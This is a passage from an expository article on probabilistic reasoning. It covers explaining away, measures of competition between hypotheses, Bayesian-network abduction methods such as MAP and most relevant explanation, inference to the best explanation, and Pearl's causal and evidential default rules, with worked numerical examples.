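Comp = ½ log [P(H | not H′, E) / P(H | H′, E)] + ½ log [P(H′ | not H, E) / P(H′ | H, E)]

Each fraction is the probability of one hypothesis when the other is false, divided by its probability when the other is true. The measure is positive if the hypotheses compete, negative if they support each other, and zero if learning about one does not change the probability of the other. It is infinite if they cannot both be true.

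The direct part is the same expression without E:

½ log [P(H | not H′) / P(H | H′)] + ½ log [P(H′ | not H) / P(H′ | H)]

The indirect part uses likelihood ratios. Let L(H) be P(E | H) / P(E | not H), the support that the evidence gives H when nobody knows about H′. Let L(H given H′) be P(E | H, H′) / P(E | not H, H′), the support that remains once H′ is known to be true. The indirect part is

½ log [L(H) / L(H given H′)] + ½ log [L(H′) / L(H′ given H)]

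Schupbach and Glass prove that the direct and indirect parts add up to the total. By Bayes' rule,

P(H′ | not H, E) = P(H′ | not H) × P(E | not H, H′) / P(E | not H)

P(H′ | H, E) = P(H′ | H) × P(E | H, H′) / P(E | H)

Dividing the first line by the second gives

P(H′ | not H, E) / P(H′ | H, E) = [P(H′ | not H) / P(H′ | H)] × [L(H) / L(H given H′)]

The left side is one of the fractions in the total. The first factor on the right comes from the direct part and the second from the indirect part. Swapping H and H′ gives a matching equation for the other fraction, and averaging the logarithms gives the theorem.

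In the fire alarm network, the direct part is zero. The alarm is 57 times as likely with a fire as without one, but only 0.59 times as likely if tampering is already known. Tampering thus turns the alarm from strong evidence for fire into weak evidence against it. The alarm's likelihood ratio for tampering also falls, from 85 to 0.51, once a fire is known. In base-10 logarithms, the measure is 2.1, so each cause is on average more than 100 times as probable if the other is absent. For the wet robot, which could have been out in the rain or carrying coffee, the measure is only 0.10.

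The indirect part exactly matches explaining away only if the causes are independent before the effect is observed. The effect from the previous section has probability 0.01 with neither cause, 0.05 with A alone, 0.10 with B alone and 0.50 with both, so its product synergy is zero. If A and B usually occur together, with probability 0.4 of both, 0.4 of neither and 0.1 of each alone, the effect is 14.6 times as likely with A as without it, partly because B is usually present when A is. Once B is known, this ratio falls to 5, so the indirect part is positive. The direct part is negative and outweighs it, so A and B support each other overall.

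Another condition, which Schupbach and Glass take from Glass's earlier work, is cleaner for finding the direction alone. It is a logarithmic form of the previous section's rule that observing an effect multiplies the causes' existing odds ratio. The hypotheses compete exactly when the resulting odds ratio is below 1.

### An asteroid and a volcano

Schupbach and Glass use the mass extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs about 66 million years ago as a test case. Two proposed causes are an asteroid impact and the huge Deccan eruptions in India. An impact does not rule out eruptions, and Schupbach and Glass see no reason to think it makes eruptions less likely. If the hypotheses compete, it is because both are offered as explanations of the same evidence. In 2010, Peter Schulte and colleagues argued that the impact alone accounts for the evidence. Others replied that the evidence is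 much more probable given both events than given only the impact.

The reply does not by itself show that the hypotheses support each other. In a noisy-OR, a second cause also makes the effect more probable, and yet the causes always compete. Rearranging the sign test shows what the critics need if the two events were independent:

P(E | both) / P(E | impact only) > P(E | volcanism only) / P(E | neither)

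Volcanism has to multiply the probability of the evidence by a larger factor if there was an impact than if there wasn't. This could be true if the eruptions had put life under a strain that became fatal only when the asteroid struck, but not if the eruptions could easily have caused the extinction by themselves.

In one of Schupbach and Glass's numerical scenarios, two independent hypotheses each have a prior of 0.1, and the evidence has probability 0.8 if both are true and 0.08 if neither is. The hypotheses compete if the evidence has a probability above about 0.25 when only one of them is true, and support each other if it is below that. They therefore support each other at 0.2 and compete at 0.5, although adding the second cause makes the evidence more probable in both cases.

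In 2015, Paul Renne and colleagues argued that the impact had accelerated the Deccan eruptions. If so, the impact hypothesis would directly support the volcanism hypothesis, which could offset their competition over the evidence. In another of Schupbach and Glass's scenarios, the hypotheses may be related and the evidence has probability 0.5 when only one of them is true, with the other figures unchanged. The competition disappears when one hypothesis raises the probability of the other from 0.1 to 0.3. If it raises the probability further, finding evidence of an impact would make volcanism more probable.

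### What goes wrong when a model allows only one

A modeller might still treat compatible hypotheses as mutually exclusive because it simplifies the calculation. To see the drawback, suppose that rain and coffee each have a prior of 0.5 and the robot is wet. An exclusive model rules out rain and coffee occurring together. Following Schupbach and Glass's method, we scale down the two priors so that the chance of at least one cause stays at 0.75, and set the probability of wetness given each cause to its value when the other cause is absent.

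| Given a wet robot | Correct model | Exclusive model |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Coffee | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Both | 0.40 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The exclusive model correctly ranks rain first, but it lowers the probability of coffee from 0.5 to 0.39, although a wet robot should raise it to 0.62. If someone then sees the coffee, the exclusive model lowers the probability of rain to 0, while the correct probability is 0.64.

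Schupbach and Glass ran simulations to measure how often such errors occur. Each run began with a randomly generated correct model of two hypotheses and one piece of evidence. The evidence was least likely if neither hypothesis was true and most likely if both were. The program built the corresponding exclusive model, picked its most probable hypothesis and checked whether the correct model gave the same answer. It did this ten million times at each of several levels of direct competition, on a scale from −1, where the hypotheses entail each other, to 1, where they exclude each other. At 0.5, each hypothesis is on average three times as likely if the other is false as if it is true.

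The exclusive model found the most probable hypothesis in more than 97% of runs when direct competition was above about 0.5, and in close to 90% or more whenever it was positive. As direct competition approached −1, accuracy fell to 70%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

The exclusive model did much worse when Schupbach and Glass measured the share of all hypotheses with a posterior above 0.5 that it identified. This share was already below 75% at a competition level of 0.3, and it fell to 35% near −1. An exclusive model can select only one hypothesis, so it must miss at least one when both are more likely true than false. In later simulations, a model that treated the hypotheses as independent had a similar weakness. It did well at finding the most probable hypothesis if there was some competition, but it could miss a second one that might well be true.

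These percentages depend on how the program drew its random probabilities, so they are not error rates for any real diagnostic system. But the risk of missing a second hypothesis does not depend on the sampling. The single-fault assumption in diagnosis creates the same risk because it leaves out combinations of faults.

It can be reasonable to accept both hypotheses even when they compete. In a third version of Schupbach's burglary example, Moriarty always leaves a pendant marked "M" and Smith always floods the house. They are enemies again, but Bob finds both a pendant and a flood. Suppose that beforehand the probability is 0.45 that only Moriarty burgled the house, 0.45 that only Smith did, 0.01 that both did and 0.09 that neither did. Suppose also that the probability of finding both clues is 0.9 if both men burgled the house, 0.01 if only one did and 0.0001 if neither did. Given the clues,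 the probability that Moriarty was there is 0.75, and the same is true for Smith. Learning that Smith was there lowers Moriarty's probability to 0.67, so the two hypotheses still compete. Yet the most probable combination is that both were there, at 0.50, compared with 0.25 for each acting alone.

### Henderson's defence of exclusivity

Henderson (2022), in *On the mutual exclusivity of competing hypotheses*, argues that rival theories exclude each other if we compare them at the right level. She separates general theories from the specific hypotheses they generate. In the extinction case, one general theory is a causal graph in which only the impact has an arrow to the extinction, and another is a graph in which both the impact and volcanism do.

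These theories seem compatible, because setting the strength of volcanism's arrow to zero makes the second graph yield the same probabilities as the first. If each theory were simply the set of probability distributions it can generate, the first would be a special case of the second and could never be more probable, so scientists could not prefer the simpler theory on grounds of probability. Henderson replies by distinguishing a graph from the set of distributions it generates. The first graph represents a world in which volcanism could not contribute to the extinction, and the second represents a world in which it could, even if its contribution was negligible, so the two theories cannot both be true.

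She makes the same argument about fitting curves to data. One theory is that a straight-line process produced the data, and the other is that a quadratic process did. Suppose each has a prior of 0.5, and the quadratic process has a 0.01 chance of producing a straight line. The probability of a straight line is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.505. The probability of a curve with a quadratic formula is 1, because a straight line has such a formula with its squared term set to zero. A straight line is therefore no more probable than a curve with a quadratic formula, as the laws of probability require, while the two processes remain exclusive alternatives with equal priors.

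An older way to make the hypotheses mutually exclusive is to redefine the quadratic theory so that its squared term cannot be zero. Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober objected that this "merely changes the subject". Schupbach and Glass object similarly to replacing "there was an impact" with "the impact was the primary cause of the extinction". There can be only one primary cause, but the new hypothesis already entails that the extinction happened, so we can't meaningfully ask how probable it makes the extinction. The original hypotheses can also continue to weaken each other's support.

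Henderson avoids the first manoeuvre because she leaves the quadratic theory intact. But her argument concerns which graph is correct, while explaining away concerns the values of variables within one graph. In the alarm network, the arrows from tampering and fire mean that either can set off the alarm, and a separate variable represents whether someone tampered with it tonight. A technician may be certain that both arrows belong there and still need to know whether there is a fire. Learning of the tampering then lowers the probability of fire without changing the graph, so a choice between exclusive graphs cannot account for the change.

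Schupbach and Glass note in their introduction to *Conjunctive Explanations*, the 2023 book containing Henderson's chapter, that on her view it could never be rational to accept two competing explanations together. That is reasonable for two incompatible graphs, but it doesn't apply to Moriarty and Smith. The dinosaur debate involves both kinds of question. Geologists have ample evidence that the Deccan eruptions took place, and much of the debate is therefore about whether the eruptions contributed to the extinction, which Henderson's graphs fit well.

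To get exclusive alternatives without changing the question, a modeller can list every combination: fire only, tampering only, both and neither. Exactly one of these must be true, and the list loses no information. The errors in the simulations come from leaving out "both".

### Exclusion and selection effects

Explaining away differs from logical exclusion, although in both cases one hypothesis becomes less probable when another turns out to be true. If two hypotheses exclude each other, learning that one is true reduces the probability of the other to 0, whether or not anyone has observed an effect. Explaining away between independent causes, such as fire and tampering, occurs only when there is evidence of their shared effect, and it usually leaves the other cause possible.

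Evidence can also make independent causes mutually exclusive. This would happen if the coin detector described earlier went off only when exactly one of the two coins landed heads. It is the extreme case of explaining away, in which the effect cannot occur when both causes are present.

Berkson's paradox, named after Joseph Berkson, whose hospital figures appeared in the previous section, involves the same arithmetic as explaining away but a different inference. It arises when two traits are unrelated in a population but related in a sample because both influence selection into the sample. The mistake is to infer that the traits are also related in the population.

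Suppose fires occur on 1% of nights, whether or not someone tampers with the fire alarm, and an insurer keeps records only of nights when the alarm sounded. In those records, there was a fire on 0.6% of the nights with tampering and on 99% of the nights without it, so the insurer might wrongly conclude that tampering prevents fires. A firefighter who answers an alarm and learns of tampering should still use the 0.6% figure, because the alarm sounded that night.

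Selection can also create a positive correlation, as it did between diabetes and cholecystitis in Berkson's hospital figures. To find out whether diabetes makes cholecystitis more likely, a researcher needs data on people outside the hospital, just as the insurer needs records of the nights when the alarm did not go off.

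## Choosing among explanations

A doctor usually has to settle on a diagnosis instead of continuing to consider every combination of causes. Abduction is the process of making that choice. Logic-based systems first define which combinations count as explanations, and probabilistic systems rank them.

### Explanations as sets of assumptions

Schmidt, Maizia and colleagues (2026), in *Representative Sets in Propositional Abduction*, use the standard logical definition. A reasoner has a knowledge base of rules, a set of hypotheses it may assume, and an observation. A set of hypotheses is an explanation if

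- together with the rules, it entails the observation, and
- it is consistent with the rules.

The assumptions in an explanation must be consistent, because a contradiction entails every statement and would therefore explain everything. An explanation is minimal if no proper subset of it is an explanation.

In one example, a patient has a high fever. According to the rules, a weakened immune system leads to a high fever when it occurs with a bacterial infection, a viral infection or severe stress, and nobody has both infections at once. The fever has three minimal explanations, each pairing the weakened immune system with one of the other conditions. Adding severe stress to the weakened immune system and a bacterial infection gives another explanation, but not a minimal one.

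*Complexity of Faceted Explanations in Propositional Abduction* (2025) calls a hypothesis relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal explanation and necessary if it belongs to all of them. Here, the weakened immune system is necessary and the other three conditions are only relevant. If the rules cover every cause of fever, a doctor can conclude that the patient has a weakened immune system without deciding which of the other conditions accompanied it.

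The definition doesn't determine which of the three explanations to choose. Counting assumptions doesn't help, because each explanation has two. Even when the counts differ, a smaller set of assumptions is guaranteed to be at least as probable as a larger one only if the larger set contains it. For example, two independent conditions that each affect 10% of patients occur together in 1% of patients, ten times as often as a single disease that affects 0.1%.

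Poole added probabilities to abduction partly because a diagnostic problem of realistic size has far too many logically possible diagnoses to consider, most of them extremely unlikely. Discarding diagnoses with a low prior probability is risky, since an unlikely event may have happened. He therefore wanted programs to avoid generating diagnoses with a low posterior probability, which takes the observations into account.

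### Four ways to rank causes and combinations

In a Bayesian network, the simplest approach is to compute the posterior of each cause separately. The most probable explanation instead assigns a value to every unobserved variable at once. Maximum a posteriori assignment, or MAP, does this only for variables the user has chosen, such as the diseases, and sums over the rest. *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks* (Yuan, Lim and Lu, 2014) proposed a method that also decides which of the chosen variables to mention.

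| Method | What it finds, given evidence e | Irrelevant variables |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior of each cause | P(h \| e) for each cause h | sums over them |
| Most probable explanation | the assignment u to all unobserved variables that maximises P(u \| e) | gives each one a value |
| MAP | the assignment m to the chosen variables that maximises P(m \| e), which is the sum of P(m, i \| e) over all values i of the others | sums over those outside the chosen set, but gives each one inside it a value |
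| Most relevant explanation | the assignment x to any non-empty subset of the chosen variables that maximises P(e \| x) / P(e \| not x) | leaves them out |

Suppose the only evidence is that the fire alarm sounded. The posterior probability is 0.367 for fire and 0.633 for tampering. The most probable explanation is that someone tampered with the alarm, there is no fire or smoke, people are leaving, and Sam reports it. Its probability is only 0.41, and it includes the leaving and the report, which don't explain the alarm because they are effects of it. MAP over fire and tampering gives "tampering, no fire", with probability 0.63.

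MAP works well here because the user picked the right variables. If the user also includes a fair coin tossed in another building, MAP must assign it heads or tails, and the probability of the explanation halves to 0.31. Ranking explanations by the likelihood P(e | x) doesn't exclude the coin either, because the alarm is equally probable given "tampering and heads" and given "tampering" alone.

Yuan and colleagues' score, the generalised Bayes factor, does get rid of it. The factor can also be written as the odds of x given the evidence divided by the prior odds of x. For a single true-or-false cause it is the ordinary likelihood ratio, which is 57 for fire and 85 for tampering. For "tampering and heads" it is only 46. To see why, suppose the evidence raises the probability of x from p to rp, with r above 1. The factor is then

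r(1 − p) / (1 − rp)

Adding an independent event with probability q changes p to pq and leaves r unchanged. Since the expression increases with p, the addition lowers its value.

A related variable also has to earn its place. Yuan and colleagues show that adding y to an explanation x raises the score only if

P(e | x, y) / P(e | x, not y) > P(not x) / P(not x | e)

The left side is the conditional Bayes factor, which measures how much y still helps to explain the evidence once x is known. For tampering, the right side is 0.98/0.367, or 2.67. The left side is 0.59 for adding "fire" and 1.7 for adding "no fire". Both are below 2.67, so the most relevant explanation is "tampering" alone, which leaves open whether there was a fire. The conditional Bayes factor also shows when explaining away occurs. With the other causes held fixed, learning A lowers the probability of B given their common effect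 exactly when it lowers the conditional Bayes factor of B.

The methods disagree more sharply on a circuit that Yuan and colleagues use as a test. Current can reach the output through gate A, or through gate B followed by C or D. Every gate should be open, so a closed gate is defective. The prior probabilities of a defect are 0.016 for A, 0.1 for B, 0.15 for C and 0.1 for D. Current is flowing, so at least one gate must be defective.

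| Method | Answer |
|---|---|
| Most probable single defect | B (0.649) |
| MAP | B and C defective, A and D working |
| Highest likelihood | all four defective |
| Most relevant explanation | B and C defective |

B is the most probable single defect, but it cannot account for the current without C or D. The MAP explanation includes a sufficient pair of defects, B and C, but it also includes the working states of A and D, which explain little. The likelihood is highest when every gate is closed, however improbable that is. The generalised Bayes factor is 42.6 for B and C, 39.4 for A alone and 35.9 for B and D. Once B and C are known to be defective, the factor for A drops to 1.03, so adding A to the explanation contributes almost nothing.

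An engineer would expect these three faults from the wiring diagram, which counts in the method's favour. But the choice between A alone and B with C depends on a small difference in score, and the example has no independent standard for judging which explanation is better.

### When the best explanation omits the most probable cause

Suppose that a patient's symptoms leave three possibilities:

| Diseases present | Posterior |
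|---|---|
| D1 alone | 0.35 |
| D2 and D3 | 0.33 |
| D2 and D4 | 0.32 |

The most probable explanation is D1 alone, even though the patient has D2 with probability 0.65. That probability is split between two explanations, at 0.33 and 0.32, and each is less probable than D1 alone. MAP over all four diseases also selects D1 alone, but MAP over only D1 and D2 selects D2 without D1.

In *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations*, Park and Darwiche (2011) warn against taking the states of a few variables from the most probable explanation, because those states are usually not the most probable combination for those variables. They add that choosing the most probable state of each variable separately doesn't solve the problem. Here, that method would select D2 present and the other three absent, a combination with probability 0.

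The most relevant explanation depends on the priors as well as the posteriors. Suppose that 0.70% of people have D1 alone, 0.66% have D2 with D3, and 0.64% have D2 with D4. Each of these combinations always causes the symptoms, and everyone else is healthy. The generalised Bayes factor is then 141 for D2, 76 for D1 and 74 for D2 with D3, so the method selects D2. Now suppose that another 9% of people have D2 alone, without symptoms. The posteriors stay the same, but D2 is a much weaker explanation because most people who have it are well. Its factor falls to 16, and the method selects D1, even though the patient probably has D2.

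The amount of detail in a model can produce the same split. Yuan and colleagues discuss Solomon Shimony's example of Mr Smith, who is healthy with probability 0.8. If healthy, he goes hiking with probability 0.9; if unwell, he stays at home with probability 0.8. His chance of surviving the holiday is 0.99 if he is healthy, 0.9 if he is unwell at home and 0.1 if he is unwell on a hike. Given that he survives, the MAP explanation is "healthy and hiking", with probability 0.76. If the modeller replaces "hiking" with 100 equally likely trails, the probability that he is healthy and on any particular trail is less than 0.01, and the MAP explanation becomes "unwell and at home", with probability 0.15. The probability that he is healthy is 0.84 in both versions. The generalised Bayes factor is also highest for "healthy" in both, at 0.99/0.74, or 1.34.

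Explaining away changes degrees of belief, whereas abduction selects an explanation and can discard a cause that is still likely. This is a bigger problem if a program then treats the selected explanation as fact. If a test established that the patient had D1, the probability of D2 should fall from 0.65 to 0. A program that selects D1 and then assumes it is true also reduces the probability of D2 to 0, even though no test has been done.

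The right output depends on the decision. A doctor who can treat only one disease immediately should treat D2 if the benefits and risks are the same for either treatment, because that would be correct for 65 patients in 100, compared with 35 for the other disease. A mechanic who has to order a complete set of parts may need the most probable combination instead, because a set chosen by considering each part separately might not repair any fault that could have occurred.

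### Does a better explanation deserve extra belief?

So far, the ranking of explanations has used only probabilities. Many philosophers think that good explanations also have other virtues, such as simplicity, generality and coherence with established theories. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation, the textbook rule of inference to the best explanation is to infer that whichever candidate best explains the evidence is true.

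The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected that the best available explanation may be only "the best of a bad lot". People have reason to believe the best candidate they have thought of only if the true explanation is probably among the candidates, and they rarely have grounds to assume that. The objection also applies to a Bayesian network that omits a cause. Adding a leak probability to account for omitted causes partly remedies this, but the modeller still has to estimate it.

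Douven and Schupbach (2015), in *Probabilistic alternatives to Bayesianism*, defend a version that replaces outright acceptance with degrees of belief. For hypotheses of which exactly one is true, the new probability of Hᵢ after learning E is

[P(Hᵢ) × P(E | Hᵢ) + bonus(Hᵢ, E)] / sum over all j of [P(Hⱼ) × P(E | Hⱼ) + bonus(Hⱼ, E)]

One rule gives a probability bonus only to the hypothesis that best explains the evidence E. This rule agrees with Bayes' rule only if the bonus is always zero.

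In an experiment by Schupbach, urn A holds 30 black balls and 10 white ones, and urn B holds 15 black and 25 white. The experimenter tosses a fair coin to choose an urn and draws a black ball from it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the ball came from urn A is 0.375/0.5625, or 0.667. If urn A's 0.375 gets a bonus of 0.1 because urn A explains the black ball better, the probability becomes 0.475/0.6625, or 0.717.

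Van Fraassen attacked such rules with a betting argument due to David Lewis, as *On the pragmatic and epistemic virtues of inference to the best explanation* recounts. The urn example shows how this kind of argument works. Before the draw, someone who plans to use the bonus considers £66.67 a fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if the urn is A, with the sale cancelled if the ball is white. A bookmaker buys this ticket from the bettor at that price and sells the bettor a second ticket, which pays £5.03 if the ball is black, for its fair price of £2.83. If the ball is black, the bettor now considers £71.70 a fair price for the first ticket and buys it back, losing £5.03 whichever urn it was. The second ticket's payout covers that loss, but the bettor is still down the £2.83 paid for it. If the ball is white, the first sale is cancelled and the second ticket pays nothing, so the bettor again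 loses £2.83.

Douven doesn't regard this argument, or related arguments about accuracy, as decisive. A guaranteed loss to a bookmaker who knows the rule in advance is a practical defect, and a rule might compensate for it by reaching the truth sooner. The urns could illustrate such an advantage. Suppose that a Bayesian and an explanationist each accept a hypothesis once its probability reaches 0.7. After a white ball, both accept urn B, with probabilities of 0.714 and 0.767 respectively. After a black ball, only the explanationist accepts urn A, while the Bayesian waits for another draw. The explanationist always decides after one draw and is right 69% of the time, while the Bayesian decides after one draw in 44% of cases and is right in 71% of those.

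If both had to name an urn after one draw, they would always name the same one, so neither would be right more often. In general, when the priors and likelihoods are correct, no rule can name the true hypothesis more often on average than choosing the one with the highest posterior. In *The Art of Abduction* (2022), Douven scored several rules on the accuracy of their probabilities and found that some did better than Bayes' rule. Such an advantage must come from priors that don't match the real frequencies, from particular cases rather than the overall average, or from a measure that rewards something else, such as speed. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews nevertheless credits the book with significant progress towards showing that abduction matters both psychologically and epistemically.

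The bonus also has to go to the right hypothesis. Douven and Schupbach describe three measures of how well H explains E:

- Karl Popper's: [P(E | H) − P(E)] / [P(E | H) + P(E)]
- I. J. Good's: the natural logarithm of P(E | H) / P(E)
- Schupbach and Jan Sprenger's: [P(H | E) − P(H | not E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | not E)]

For any given evidence, all three rank hypotheses by P(E | H) and ignore the priors. When the fire alarm sounds, they rank "fire alone", which makes the alarm 99% likely, above "tampering alone", which makes it 85% likely. Bayes' rule gives "tampering alone" a probability of 0.63 and "fire alone" 0.36. Adding a bonus of 0.01 for "fire alone" reverses the order, with "tampering alone" at 0.46 and "fire alone" at 0.54. In the urn example, the same bonus would raise the probability of urn A only from 0.667 to 0.672. The bonus has a larger effect in the alarm example because the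 rule adds it to the product of the prior and the likelihood, which is tiny when the evidence is rare. A workable rule would therefore have to adjust the bonus to the evidence. Douven and Schupbach leave the size of the bonus open and present the rule as a schema.

There is some experimental evidence that explanatory judgments affect how people update their beliefs. In one experiment, 26 participants watched ten balls being drawn, without replacement, from one of two urns. After each draw, they rated how well each urn explained the balls so far and estimated the probability that the balls came from urn A. The correct probabilities alone accounted for 83% of the variation in the estimates, and adding the participants' explanatory ratings raised this to 90%. But participants gave the ratings and the estimates at almost the same moment, so some may have rated an urn as a good explanation because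 they already thought it probable. Predicting people's beliefs more accurately also doesn't show that those beliefs are rational.

Dellsén's *Abductive Reasoning in Science* takes an intermediate position, treating abductive reasoning as a collection of strategies for approximating probabilistic reasoning. On this view, explanatory virtues can help someone who cannot do the full probability calculation, but they do not add to the probability that calculation gives a hypothesis.

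### The cost of computing an explanation

Complexity theorists classify problems by how the work grows with the size of the input. They call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time. In an NP problem, a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, although finding one may be much harder. In a PP problem, the task is to decide whether more than half of a huge set of possibilities have some property, which requires counting. NP^PP combines the two, so checking even one candidate requires counting. In a Σ₂ᵖ problem, checking a candidate means showing that it has no counterexample. A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in that class.

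| Task, as a yes-or-no question | Complexity | Sufficient conditions for tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Does a logical explanation exist? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | only definite clauses |
| Does a cause's posterior exceed a threshold? | PP-complete | low treewidth |
| Does some full assignment, together with the evidence, exceed a threshold? | NP-complete | low treewidth, or a highly probable best explanation |
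| The same question for chosen variables only (MAP) | NP^PP-complete | a highly probable best assignment, plus either low treewidth or few variables to sum over |

In the logical case, the consistency condition causes much of the difficulty. Definite clauses can never contradict one another, so a program can assume every hypothesis, check that the observation follows, and then drop hypotheses one at a time as long as it still follows. The remaining hypotheses form a minimal explanation. The fever example also has a rule that excludes having both infections, so it needs Horn clauses, a slightly larger class. Finding an explanation from Horn clauses is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP), according to *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics* (2010). Even with definite clauses, deciding whether a particular hypothesis belongs to some minimal explanation is NP-complete.

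*Most Probable Explanations In Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2011) shows how a Bayesian network can encode a logical formula. Each variable in the formula becomes a node that is true or false with equal probability, and each "and", "or" or "not" becomes a node whose probability table reproduces its truth table. If the evidence is that the whole formula is true, any assignment with a probability above zero satisfies the formula. Finding such an assignment is NP-hard, and so is finding one whose probability is within any fixed factor of the best. Kwisthout argues that Bayesian abduction can't be defended as a plausible model of the mind by saying that people only approximate it, because without restrictions on the network the approximation is intractable too.

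Treewidth measures how densely the variables in a network are connected. It is 1 for a tree and 2 for the fire alarm network, where a line added between the two causes, fire and tampering, forms a triangle with the alarm. Standard algorithms process one variable at a time, and their running time grows exponentially only with the treewidth, so large networks with sparse connections are often manageable.

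Finding the best explanation is also faster when that explanation is highly probable, because a program can abandon any partial assignment whose probability has fallen too low. One algorithm takes time proportional to the number of variables times 2^(log q / log(1 − q)), where q is the probability that the explanation has to exceed. The exponential factor is 2 when q is 0.5, but nearly four million when q is 0.1.

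MAP can be hard even in networks with low treewidth. Park and Darwiche show that it remains NP-complete on polytrees, networks with at most one path between any two variables. This is because a program has to sum over the unwanted variables before it looks for the maximum, which can force it to process variables in an order that requires a lot of computation. The sum has to come first because the two operations don't commute. In the example with four diseases, summing over D3 and D4 first gives D2 a probability of 0.65, whereas taking the maximum first selects D1 at 0.35.

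Finding the most relevant explanation is also NP-hard, and the search has to consider subsets of the chosen variables as well as their values. Zhu and Yuan's *An Exact Algorithm for Solving Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks* made exact search practical for larger problems by calculating an upper bound on the score, which lets a program skip groups of candidates that cannot have the highest score. For MAP, many of the variables to be summed over are irrelevant to the answer, so Kwisthout's *Most Frugal Explanations in Bayesian Networks* proposes sampling values for those variables instead of summing over them.

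A program could also reduce the risk of omitting a likely cause by reporting several explanations. In the example with four diseases, D2 appears in two of the top three. Finding the k most probable explanations is tractable if both k and the treewidth are small, but the top few are often nearly identical. Finding alternatives that differ substantially from the best assignment is no easier than MAP, according to *Finding dissimilar explanations in Bayesian networks* (2018). Schmidt and colleagues ask instead whether a small set of explanations can represent all the others. In the fever example, "weakened immune system and stress" differs from every other explanation by at most two hypotheses, so it could represent them all if a difference of two is acceptable. But a doctor who saw only that explanation would not learn that an infection was possible.

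## Withdrawing a conclusion when a better explanation arrives

A driver whose car won't start may conclude that the battery is dead. If a mechanic then finds that the starter has burned out, the driver should withdraw that conclusion, although the car still doesn't start and nobody has tested the battery. This is nonmonotonic inference, in which adding a premise can remove the support that earlier premises gave a conclusion.

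Explaining away leads someone to withdraw a conclusion when it lowers the probability of a cause below the level at which they accept it. Suppose a security guard accepts any statement with a probability above 0.5. When the fire alarm sounds, the guard accepts that someone tampered with it (0.633), then withdraws that conclusion on smelling smoke (0.029). The probability doesn't always fall below the threshold. In the wet robot example, rain still had a probability of 0.64 after the coffee was taken into account, so the guard would still accept it.

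A Bayesian network adjusts the probability of a conclusion by arithmetic when a better explanation arrives. Much of the early work on nonmonotonic inference used rules without numbers, which makes it hard to say which new facts should cancel which conclusions.

### Default rules and rival causes

A default rule allows a conclusion unless something counts against it. Bochman's *Default Logic as a Species of Causal Reasoning* describes how such rules work in Raymond Reiter's default logic, one of the original systems of this kind. Each rule has a premise A, some assumptions and a conclusion C. A reasoner who accepts A and can consistently make each assumption should accept C.

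An obvious rule for the car is "if the car doesn't start, and it is consistent to assume that the battery is dead, conclude that the battery is dead". This rule cannot explain away the dead battery when the mechanic finds a burned-out starter. The two faults are compatible, so the assumption remains consistent and the rule still applies. A modeller could change the assumption to "the starter works", then add "the spark plugs are in place" and "there is petrol in the tank", but every rule about a car that won't start would need such a list.

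Pearl argued in *Embracing Causality in Formal Reasoning* (1987) that listing exceptions is the wrong remedy. His main example is two stories about a boy called Joe, who is at least six. Both stories contain the default rule "if Joe can read and write, he is over 7".

| | Shakespeare story | Professor story |
|---|---|---|
| New fact | Joe can recite passages from Shakespeare | Joe's father is a professor of English |
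| New default rule | if he can recite Shakespeare, he can read | if his father is an English professor, he can read |
| Sensible conclusion | Joe is over 7 | none about his age |

In both stories, a fact triggers a rule whose conclusion is the premise of another rule, so a system that uses only the form of the rules must conclude both times that Joe is over 7. But his father's job is not evidence that Joe is older. If there was already some sign that Joe could read, his father's job is a reason to be less confident that he is over 7, because his father may have taught him early. Being over 7 and having a professor for a father are both causes of reading, and one partly explains the other away.

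Pearl had two objections to repairing the rule with an exception, as in "if Joe can read, he is over 7, unless his father is an English professor". First, many circumstances can help a young child to read, and a rule that mentioned all of them would be unmanageable. Second, a complete list would block conclusions that ought to stand. If a test shows that Joe reads as well as a ten-year-old, he is probably over 7 even if his father is an English professor, but the exception would still block that conclusion.

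It therefore matters how someone came to believe that Joe can read. A test result needs an explanation, which his age provides, but a prediction from his father's job needs no explanation beyond the job.

Pearl's next example shows that the source of a belief can affect what follows from it, even when the strength of the belief would suggest the opposite conclusion. Joe seemed unable to stand up, so an onlooker believed he was injured. Harry seemed injured, so the onlooker believed he would be unable to stand up. The onlooker believes the same two things about each man, but Joe is more likely to be drunk. Injury and drunkenness can each make someone unable to stand, and the onlooker has observed this effect only in Joe's case. Joe is still more likely to be drunk if he had only slight difficulty standing and the onlooker was sure that Harry could not stand at all. Blood on the floor would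 make it less likely that Joe was drunk, because it supports injury as the explanation, but it would not change the probability that Harry was drunk.

### Causal and evidential rules

Pearl proposed labelling every default rule as causal or evidential. A causal rule, such as fire →c smoke, runs from a cause to an effect that people would expect. An evidential rule, such as smoke →e fire, runs from an observation to its explanation. Beliefs have labels too. A belief is evidential if it comes directly from an evidential rule, and causal if every known way of reaching it ends with a causal rule. Observed facts count as evidential. The labels determine which inferences a system may make:

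| Rule | Belief in P | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| P →c Q | causal | Q, as a causal belief |
| P →c Q | evidential | Q, as a causal belief |
| P →e Q | evidential | Q, as an evidential belief |
| P →e Q | causal | nothing: this step is forbidden |

A prediction can therefore support further predictions, but never an inference back to a cause. In the professor story, "Joe can read" comes from a causal rule, so the evidential rule from reading to age does not apply. In the Shakespeare story, both rules are evidential, so the conclusion about Joe's age follows. It also follows if a test shows that Joe can read, even if his father is a professor.

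Forbidding the use of a predicted effect as evidence for a cause also prevents circular reasoning. Without this rule, someone who guessed that it had rained could predict wet grass, then use that prediction as evidence of rain.

Pearl's rain and sprinkler example uses eight rules, two for each causal connection:

```
rain →c wet_grass            wet_grass →e rain
sprinkler →c wet_grass       wet_grass →e sprinkler
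wet_grass →c shiny_grass     shiny_grass →e wet_grass
wet_grass →c wet_shoes       wet_shoes →e wet_grass
```

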